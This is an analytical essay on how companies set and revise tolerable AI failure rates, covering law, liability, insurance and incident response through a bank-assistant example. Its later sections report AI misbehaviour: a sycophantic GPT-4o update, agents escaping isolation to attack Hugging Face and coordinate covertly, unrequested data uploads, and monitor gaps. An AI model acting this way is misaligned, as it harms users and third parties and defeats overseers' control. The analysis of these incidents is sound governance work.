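Critics can reply that such numbers look like measurements but are mostly guesses. In the example above, suppose the extra chance of success per person could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The developer would need no safeguards at the low end of that range, but would have to stop 99.5% of attackers at the high end. A company that reported only the middle estimate would hide how widely the required safeguards vary.

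Khlaaf gives a deeper reason for doubt in her objection to hardware methods. A new model's failures are systematic, so engineers can't take a failure rate from records of similar parts, and calculating one may distract them from looking for the flaw. But she doesn't reject probabilities altogether. Her example risk assessment rates the likelihood of biased output as "occasional", which she defines as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

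A range like this is the best reply to the objection. If the developer publishes the range and the assumptions behind it, an expert on terrorism can dispute the figure of 20 people and a biologist can dispute the chance of success. Neither could do so if the developer wrote only "unlikely", which hides the same uncertainty. When the range is so wide that it includes both "no safeguards needed" and "99.5%", the estimate can't settle the decision, which is why Koessler and colleagues don't want the decision to rest on it alone.

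The objection is much weaker for everyday failures. A bank can trace 500 uncaught fabrications, or more if needed, to see how many did serious harm. No one can do this with biological attacks, so deployers have less excuse than developers for leaving out the number.

### Safety cases

A developer can also make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This doesn't require calculating a single overall probability. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs used safety cases long before AI developers did. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had adopted safety cases for its models, and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

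SaferAI's researchers describe three common kinds of argument, which also apply to an AI agent in a bank:

- The model can't do the harm. An assistant without access to the payment system can't send a payment.
- Controls would stop the harm. A separate program rejects any payment to an account that isn't on the approved list.
- The model is unlikely to attempt the harm. In 3,000 realistic tests, it never tried to make an unauthorized payment.

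The last argument depends on a failure rate, unlike the argument about access, which requires no statistics. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support a limit no lower than 1 in 1,000, and only if the model didn't recognize them as tests.

Reviewers still need a definition of "acceptable" to judge a safety case against. If the board hasn't provided one, the people who write the case will effectively choose the definition.

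### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act comes closest to the language of risk appetite. Its requirements for high-risk systems cover AI that assesses whether someone should get a loan, but probably not a bank's chatbot that only answers questions about fees. Article 9 requires measures that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. As with the similar standard for medical devices, the provider makes the first judgment. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider has to declare in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

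The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Separate rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold based on computation rather than the model's behavior. Developers of such models can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

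METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for frameworks that follow both the EU code and California's law. Its example of an unacceptable risk is a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own at the level of a nation state, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. A company could test for this, but like the frameworks that SaferAI graded, the example describes a capability rather than a probability. xAI's June 2026 framework uses the code's terms and has fewer numbers than the previous version, so a developer can evidently follow the code without publishing a failure rate.

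New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and doesn't set an acceptable failure rate either.

California's SB 53 sets numeric thresholds for how severe a catastrophe must be. As quoted in xAI's December 2025 framework, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. HSE also uses the figure of 50 for major accidents, but it gives a frequency as well, while California uses only the word "material".

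SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines make a framework's promises more credible, but they may also discourage companies from making precise ones. A developer that promises its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions can be fined if a test finds that it answers 2 in 20, while a violation is much harder to prove if the developer only promised to keep risks "acceptable". If the law required every large developer to state a number, even one of its own choosing, companies that make vague promises would lose that advantage.

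## Who bears the risk that remains?

When the bank's directors accept up to 20 serious harms a year, customers will bear the losses first. Contracts, the law and insurance then determine how much of each loss passes to someone else.

### Signing, causing, suffering and paying

Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer she can repay her loan early without a fee. She repays it, and the bank charges her £1,400. The manager who approved the 0.5% limit on fabrication accepted this risk. The developer's model invented the answer, though the bank may have contributed by giving it an old price list. The customer bears the loss at first, but who ends up paying depends on whether she complains and what the bank can recover from others.

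With agents, the cause can be harder to identify. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that how much an agent does without asking for approval is a design choice that the developer, the deployer or the user may make.

Suppose 20 customers lose £1,400 each in an ordinary year, and a quarter of them notice, complain and get their money back. In a bad year, a faulty update gives 2,000 customers the same wrong answer, a newspaper finds out, and the bank refunds everyone. The contract caps the developer's liability at £300,000, the amount the bank pays the developer each year. The bank's insurance covers up to £1 million of losses above the first £50,000.

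| Who pays | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | £0 | £300,000, if it broke the contract |
| Insurer | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| Bank | £7,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Customers | £21,000 | £0 |
| Total | £28,000 | £2,800,000 |

Customers do worse in the ordinary year, when the failures are scattered and most go unnoticed. This also gives the bank less reason to improve. A £10,000 fix that halved the ordinary losses would save £14,000 in total but only £3,500 for the bank, so a manager who looked only at the bank's accounts would reject it. The bank should therefore count the full £28,000 of ordinary losses, whoever bears them, when it decides which fixes to buy.

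### Depositor, neighbor or patient?

A bank's shareholders provide the capital that absorbs its first losses, and the amount of capital largely determines the bank's risk capacity. Shareholders chose to invest, and they receive the profits. Depositors lose money only after the capital has run out, and even then deposit insurance usually repays them.

A chemical plant's workers and neighbors have no such cushion against an explosion, so British law requires the operator to protect both groups and requires employers to insure against injuries to their workers. A medical device maker pays for injuries caused by defects, while patients bear the side effects they were told about and accepted in return for treatment.

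The bank's customer is worse off than a depositor, because she bears the £1,400 loss until she gets the money back. Like a patient, she benefits from the product. But medicine leaflets often give the frequency of a side effect, such as "up to 1 in 100 people", while a notice that "AI can make mistakes" does not give one. If the bank has also closed its call center, she has hardly chosen the risk. She is most like the plant's neighbor, except that no regulator has set an upper limit on her risk.

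### What do the developers' contracts leave with the deployer?

Developers' standard terms leave most of the loss from a false statement with the deployer or the user. In 2025, OpenAI's US consumer terms capped its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A user paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, however much a wrong answer had cost them.

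Anthropic's commercial terms from the same year capped liability at 12 months of fees for most claims. They also made the customer responsible for judging whether an output suited its purpose and whether a person needed to review it first. Anthropic did promise to cover the customer's costs if somebody else sued over intellectual property, for example because a bank's assistant had copied a protected text. This indemnity would not have helped a bank whose assistant invented a loan term.

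Under terms like these, the developer may owe the bank nothing even in the bad year, because it never promised a particular accuracy. The bank would then pay £1.8 million instead of £1.5 million. A large customer could ask for a measurable promise, such as a fabrication rate below 0.5% on an agreed set of questions. The model would be retested after each update, and the developer would refund fees if the model failed.

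Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term in the bank's contract with a consumer does not bind the consumer, and no term can exclude the bank's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The bank can warn customers that the assistant makes mistakes, but it can't count on the warning to make them bear the resulting losses.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An early decision on a chatbot's false statement concerned a bereavement fare. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It answered that customers could apply after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused because it didn't allow applications after travel.

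Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a C$200 coupon. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

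The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't settle much law. Business Law Today notes that it didn't come from a court. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

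It also left open whether a contract term could have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't have to rule on them. In the same mailing list discussion, Low asked whether such a term would have survived scrutiny when used against a consumer.

The tribunal ruled for Moffatt because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. It didn't consider how often the chatbot was wrong, and the airline gave no information about the kind of chatbot it was. A company that had set a strict limit on its chatbot's failure rate, tested 30,000 conversations and met the limit would have a much better argument that it had taken reasonable care. If that argument succeeded, the next misled customer would lose the case and bear the loss. A strict limit could therefore reduce the number of misled customers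 but make it harder for each of them to recover their losses through a negligence claim. The company can avoid this result by promising to reimburse such losses whether or not it was careless.

### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

Air Canada lost less than the price of a flight. The claims that US states brought against OpenAI in 2026 are much larger and concern physical harm as well as money. Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14 that contain large identical passages.

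The eight states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. They are suing under consumer protection laws, so OpenAI's public statements matter as well as ChatGPT's behavior. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states argue the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing. All the alleged incidents may predate the stronger protections for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August, though the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

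OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and other safeguards and replied that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That claim is uncontroversial, but it doesn't specify how imperfect a system may be before its maker should stop calling it safe. Publishing measured failure rates and the test conditions at least makes it harder to accuse a company of hiding its failures.

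California's suit of November 16 concerns a different kind of victim. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that had never agreed to take part in the test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI didn't realize it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has ruled on these allegations. A limit on what ChatGPT may do to its users wouldn't have covered this risk, since the agents weren't part of a released product.

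These suits may also compensate few victims directly. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which go to public funds. If a court counted each of 20,000 serious fabrications as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, but the people who received the false answers would need a separate remedy.

### Does a written limit create liability?

A lawyer might reasonably worry about a board paper that accepts 20 serious harms a year, because it proves that the directors foresaw them. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors more heavily punished companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. This gives companies a reason not to write the calculation down, or not to do it.

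Ignorance is a poor defence, though. Air Canada lost even though nobody showed that it knew its chatbot was wrong, and the states accuse OpenAI of testing too little. The bank would be better placed if the same paper also recorded why it didn't choose a lower number, what the next improvement would have cost, and how it will find and repay the people it harms. British plant operators already keep similar records to show that they have reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable.

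### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's new product liability directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker failed to take reasonable care. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A substantial update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

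The directive would still not help the customer who paid the £1,400 fee. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. She would have to rely on contract law, negligence or the bank's regulator. A patient for whom an AI system prescribed the wrong drug would have a much better claim.

The law is less clear when a chatbot merely tells someone to take the wrong dose. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a health column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. A developer could argue that a false answer is information, while the injured person could argue that it is a software malfunction. The second argument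 seems stronger to the extent that the product was sold to give that person advice, but the courts will have to decide.

Failure rates could matter a great deal in such cases. In 2015, the same court held that every pacemaker or implanted defibrillator from a batch with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective, even if nobody had shown a fault in that particular device. Courts might treat an AI model with an abnormally high rate of dangerous answers the same way. Under the new directive, they can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses, so a judge could see the company's test results. Showing that the model met the company's own limit wouldn't be enough for a defense, because the legal test is the safety that people are entitled to expect.

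### What does the FCA expect?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, has been clearer about who is responsible for an AI system than about how often it may fail. On November 24, 2026, it published expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) holds the regulated firm and its senior managers responsible, whether the firm built the AI or bought it. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, including in a crisis.

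The bank's manager therefore can't pass responsibility to the developer by contract, even if the contract lets the bank recover some of the money. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that a company whose agents move money or arrange loans may need the FCA's permission even if it calls itself a technology provider. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about financial information and advice, and to back them with operational safeguards.

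Albu's account includes no maximum failure rate. The Consumer Duty, the FCA's general rule on treating customers well, requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank that sets its limit at 20 serious harms has foreseen them. It can argue that the duty requires reasonable steps rather than perfection, but it would need to show which steps it took to get from 40 harms to 20 and why it stopped there.

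Customers can also set their own limits. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes advice that consumers should approve each transaction or let an agent act only within predetermined limits, and should find out what protection they have if something goes wrong. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that six days later, the FCA again stressed clear limits on agents when it outlined good and poor practice.

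It is uncertain whether customers are protected when an AI agent makes a wrong payment. Under UK payment rules, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorize, minus at most £35. If a customer tells her agent to book a flight to Birmingham, England, and it pays for one to Birmingham, Alabama, she authorized the agent but not that flight. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the consumer, the developer, the payment provider or the merchant is liable for such errors. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, adds that one agent's mistake can spread through a chain of others, which makes its origin hard to find. The FCA has asked firms to consider these liabilities before they accept payments from agents.

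Responsibility is simpler when the agent belongs to the business. An officer of the UK's competition authority, quoted in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, said that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do.

### Will an insurer take the risk?

Some insurers are trying to avoid this risk. In January 2026, the US insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies in 2025. An exclusion like that would cost the bank another £1 million in the bad year.

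The insurers worry more about many simultaneous claims than about one large claim. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported an insurance broker's view that the industry could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with a single AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. If hundreds of banks use the same model, one faulty update could affect all of them.

Other insurers sell dedicated AI policies, some of which depend on measured performance. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and it assesses each model before insuring it. In May 2025, the Financial Times described a policy that the startup Armilla had developed with insurers at Lloyd's of London. It could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and the company suffered a loss as a result. The chatbot's initial accuracy has to be measured before such a policy can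 be written. Most companies still buy general policies, however, and insurers may ask about AI in a questionnaire for these without requiring a test.

In that example, the policy covers a fall in performance rather than the errors that remain at 95%. Similar cover for the bank would pay out when the assistant breached its limit, but the bank and its customers would still bear the 20 harms within the limit. A liability policy might cover those too, but the bank's refunds in an ordinary year total £7,000, well below the £50,000 at which its insurance starts. The FCA's rules also forbid the bank from insuring itself against FCA fines.

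### Who gets the blame?

The person blamed for a failure may have had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human supervisors of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, blaming the nearest human operator can protect the reputation of the technology and the company that designed it.

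In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a phone, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while monitoring a system that almost never needed intervention.

The bank could easily create a similar job. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each conversation reads 240 in an eight-hour day. At the permitted rate of 0.5%, about one of them contains a fabrication. If the reviewer misses it, the log will contain the reviewer's name, but not the names of the directors who accepted that rate or the manager who set the pace. People who supervise AI miss many errors even when they try, so a missed fabrication is weak evidence of negligence. The bank should assign the residual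 risk to somebody who can change the limit, hire more reviewers or switch the assistant off, rather than to a reviewer who can do none of these.

### May a company set an appetite for other people's losses?

Even when the right person has signed off, it is odd for a bank to have an appetite for its customers' losses. Shareholders can choose to risk £500 million of their own money, but directors who accept 20 serious harms are deciding how much 20 other people will lose, and those people have no part in the decision.

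If customers knew the risk, the bank could argue more convincingly that they consent to it by using the assistant. The directors' 20 harms in 2 million conversations come to 1 in 100,000, which the bank could state beside the chat window. Customers would also need a real alternative, such as a telephone line without an hour's wait. But consent can't justify harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no opportunity to refuse.

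Compensation works better for small financial losses. Repaying all 20 customers would cost £28,000 a year, or 1.4 pence per conversation, so the bank could promise to refund any loss caused by a false statement, without asking anyone to prove negligence. It would also have to look for victims, since most won't complain, and the search may cost more than the refunds. But money can't undo a death or the disclosure of somebody's medical history. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people would fear some harms even if they knew they would be fully compensated.

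Another defense is that everybody gains. Drivers put each other at risk, but most people are better off with roads than without them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), argued that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In the earlier example, customers in financial difficulty had 5% of the conversations but suffered more than half of the serious harms, so they could be worse off with the assistant even if customers as a whole gained. The bank would have to fix that before it could use this defense.

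A public standard would take part of the decision about how much risk to accept away from the company that profits, as HSE's upper limits do for industrial risk. A common maximum might suit every bank, since very different factories already share one, though a single target wouldn't. The regulator would need better data than anyone has published on how often AI systems harm people, and it might set the maximum too high at first.

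If a bank discloses the rate, keeps a human alternative and repays everyone it can find, it can justify losses of a few hundred or a few thousand pounds fairly well to the people it harms. Repayment isn't enough for deaths, serious injuries and leaked secrets, and the directors shouldn't be the only people who decide how many are acceptable. Until a regulator sets a maximum, the bank could at least show its proposed limits to a panel of customers, including some in financial difficulty, and publish its reasons if it overrules the panel.

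## How are limits revised after incidents?

Suppose the bank's assistant has been running for nine months when a newspaper reports that a customer asked it about a payment and then lost £8,000 to a fraudster. The directors want to know whether their 0.5% limit on fabrication was wrong, which depends on what investigators find in the logs.

| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant breached the limit | It was fabricating in 0.9% of conversations | Roll it back or restrict it, fix the fault, and find out why nobody noticed sooner |
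| The limit was too loose | It was fabricating in only 0.4%, but 1 in 25 uncaught fabrications did serious harm, not 1 in 100 | Recalculate the limit, which falls to 0.125% |
| The metric missed the harm | It invented nothing, but encouraged a nervous customer to go ahead | Define the new failure, measure it and give it a limit |
| The harm was within what the board accepted | The rates were as expected, and this was the 14th serious harm in nine months, against an expected 15 | Compensate the customer, fix the cause if that is cheap, and keep the limit |

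An incident can support two findings at once, for example that the fabrication rate has doubled and that the bank underestimated how often a fabrication does harm.

A single case rarely shows whether anything has changed, so the investigators need to count cases. If the bank expects 20 serious harms a year, it will have 26 or more in about 11% of years by chance alone, but 30 or more in only 2%. A year with 26 is therefore weak evidence of a change.

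The Financial Stability Board wants a bank's risk appetite statement to include the key assumptions behind its plans, which helps after an incident. If the bank recorded that its checks catch 80% of fabrications and that 1 in 100 of the rest does serious harm, investigators can test each figure separately instead of having to guess what was wrong with a limit recorded only as "0.5%".

The last finding in the table is the most convenient because it requires no change to the assistant. The chief risk officer should therefore decide whether it applies, rather than the manager whose product is under investigation.

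### How far should the estimate move?

An incident should change the bank's estimate of how often the assistant fails, but the size of the change depends on how much evidence the bank already had. Suppose it expected 1 failure of some kind in 100,000 uses, and its evidence for this was worth 100,000 uses. It then sees 2 failures in the next 50,000. A standard Bayesian calculation adds the old and new evidence together:

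new estimate = (1 + 2) ÷ (100,000 + 50,000) = 3 in 150,000, or 1 in 50,000

The estimate has doubled. The new data alone would give an estimate of 1 in 25,000, four times the old one, but relying only on that data would ignore what the bank already knew.

| Earlier evidence for "1 in 100,000" | Estimate after 2 failures in 50,000 uses | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10,000 uses | 1 in 29,000 | 3.5 times |
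| Worth 100,000 uses | 1 in 50,000 | 2 times |
| Worth 1,000,000 uses | 1 in 88,000 | 1.14 times |

Deciding how much weight to give the old evidence takes judgment. A bank that has just switched models should probably use the top row, even if it tested its old model thoroughly.

The estimate is still rough. With 3 failures in 150,000 uses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 21,000. The estimate also comes out too high if the bank starts counting on the day of the first failure, because that leaves out all the earlier uses that went well.

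The formula also assumes that failures are random. If investigators trace one false answer to an outdated price list, the bank should instead count the customers who asked about that price, since they will all have received the same false answer.

### Does a worse estimate change what is tolerable?

The failure rate the directors will accept depends on how bad the harm is, how much customers gain from the assistant, and what a safer one would cost, not on how often the assistant fails. None of these factors changed when the estimated failure rate doubled. If the limit was 1 in 40,000, an assistant that fails 1 time in 50,000 still meets it. If the limit was 1 in 80,000, the bank has to improve the assistant or restrict it. It shouldn't loosen the limit to 1 in 50,000 merely because the assistant now fails that often.

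An incident can still give directors a good reason to change the limit. They may learn that victims lose far more than £1,000, or that a cheap safeguard would have prevented the loss.

US nuclear regulation shows the two decisions separately. In 1975, a government study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (years of operation, added up across reactors). In March 1979, when American commercial reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years, a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a meltdown in the first 400 reactor-years would have been about 2%. The accident was therefore a good reason to raise the estimate, at least for reactors like that one.

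In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out how much reactor risk the public should accept in a policy statement on safety goals. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit was roughly 1 in 2 million a year. That is stricter than the 1 in a million that Britain's HSE calls broadly acceptable. The commission set a similar 0.1% goal for cancer deaths. Because the goals are based on everyday risks, a higher estimate of reactor risk can't loosen them.

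The accident that prompted these goals released little radiation, and most studies have found no detectable effect on health, so it would barely count against a goal for limiting deaths. The commission later adopted a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years for core damage itself. For a hundred reactors, that means one damaged core per century on average. A bank could similarly count dangerous fabrications that its staff caught in time, as well as those that cost somebody money.

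### What other industries do after a failure

Banks report a breach up the hierarchy, and the board must make sure someone acts on it. Chemical plants rely more on records from the field. Engineers assumed that the reactor in the earlier example would overheat once in ten years. If it overheats three times in ten years, the automatic shutdown must fail on no more than 1 demand in 600, instead of 1 in 200, because the tolerable frequency of explosions stays at 1 in 100,000 years.

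American device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They also have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A recall may follow, which for software can mean an update. This system is good at revealing unexpected kinds of failure but bad at measuring rates, because most people don't report problems. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The complaints the bank receives have the same weakness, so a month with few complaints doesn't show that the assistant met its limit.

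Under the FDA's change plans, a device maker can get revisions to a model authorized before anything goes wrong. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release updates that pass those tests without filing a new application. Changes outside the plan, or to the plan itself, generally require a new application. A bank's board could use the same arrangement for monthly model updates. Engineers could release any update that passed the agreed tests, but they couldn't make the tests easier.

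Companies that run large online services use error budgets. If a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed, its budget is the remaining 0.1%. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks must stop all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. The policy describes the halt as permission to focus on reliability, not as punishment.

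Most such policies include steps before blocking releases. In an example from Google Cloud, an automatic alert comes first, and then the reliability engineers ask the developers for help. The engineers block releases only when the 30-day error budget is gone and nobody has found the cause. Ordinary errors use half of that budget, and the other half would cover a total outage of about 22 minutes.

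A limit of 0.5% of conversations allows the bank's assistant about 770 fabrications in four weeks. At its normal rate of 0.4%, it produces about 615, which leaves about 155. A faulty update that raised the rate to 1.5% would add 60 a day and use up those 155 in less than three days, although the bank might take longer to detect the increase from its weekly sample.

One advantage of error budgets for AI is that the response is automatic, so nobody has to argue for it at the time. But halting releases doesn't remove a fault from the version customers are already using, so the bank also needs to roll the assistant back. Software teams are also supposed to use what is left of their budget on riskier changes, which is sensible when an error means reloading a page but hard to defend when a customer loses £1,000.

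### The update that flattered people

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its tests. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

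The existing tests clearly missed the harm in this case. The model did well on them, so a stricter pass mark probably wouldn't have helped. User ratings may have made the problem worse, because the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a training signal, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI also found that changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination, so a company should test the finished update as well as its parts.

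OpenAI had no numeric limit to revise after the incident. It had measured fabrication and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It then promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, but its announcement didn't specify a passing score. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* argues, based on OpenAI's own account, that the release was premature.

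The new rule might well have stopped the April update, but the rule depends on managers listening to uneasy testers, which they had just failed to do. The bank could strengthen it by letting two named testers block a release and requiring anyone who overrules them to record the reason.

### The agents that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

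OpenAI had no published limit on how often its agents might escape, but isolating them implies a limit of zero, so this incident breached it. Measurement also failed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

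OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also tightened isolation and extended monitoring to all tool-using training and evaluation of its stronger models, which uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. The company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning, part of what the monitors examine, doesn't always reveal its real goals.

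In September, OpenAI disclosed six smaller incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had uploaded data to public file-hosting sites in October and January without asking the user. These uploads were useful near misses because a model had crossed a boundary and little harm followed, though nobody could have predicted the July attack from them alone. OpenAI has since given itself six business days to publish simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer.

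A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. The article is based on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. By that month, reaching the internet triggered an automatic pause, and a central system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. California alleges that in July Hugging Face had to alert OpenAI, so the September case suggests that detection had improved. It also shows that the stronger isolation still had gaps.

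OpenAI changed several numbers, all of them response times. The 30 minutes is the time to raise an alert, while the 35 seconds is the time to obey an order. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a limit on how often a model may break out or misbehave. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires that risks be "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before a frontier training run continues, with full safety cases as a longer-term aim.

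Response times are worth limiting anyway. When the bank's assistant fabricated in 1.5% of conversations for four weeks, it caused 4.6 serious harms. Catching the fault within a week would have reduced that to 1.2. Nobody can verify the rate of a rare and severe failure, but a company can rehearse a shutdown every month and time it.

It is less clear whether the changes removed the cause. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts told of the incidents thought basic controls could have prevented a lot of them, while OpenAI blamed both its controls and unexpectedly fast progress in its models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to check whether the models learned the behavior in particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would reliably address it. If they did learn it there,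 better isolation would contain the next attempt but would not make one less likely.

### Anthropic loosens a commitment

Companies can also loosen limits without any incident. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

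Anthropic argued mainly that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also noted that governments had been slow to act. It promised regular public reports on risk, and Time reported that the company would still delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

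Time quoted Chris Painter of METR, who worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. A November 2026 statement organized by the Center for AI Safety described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company", and its organizers cited the February decision.

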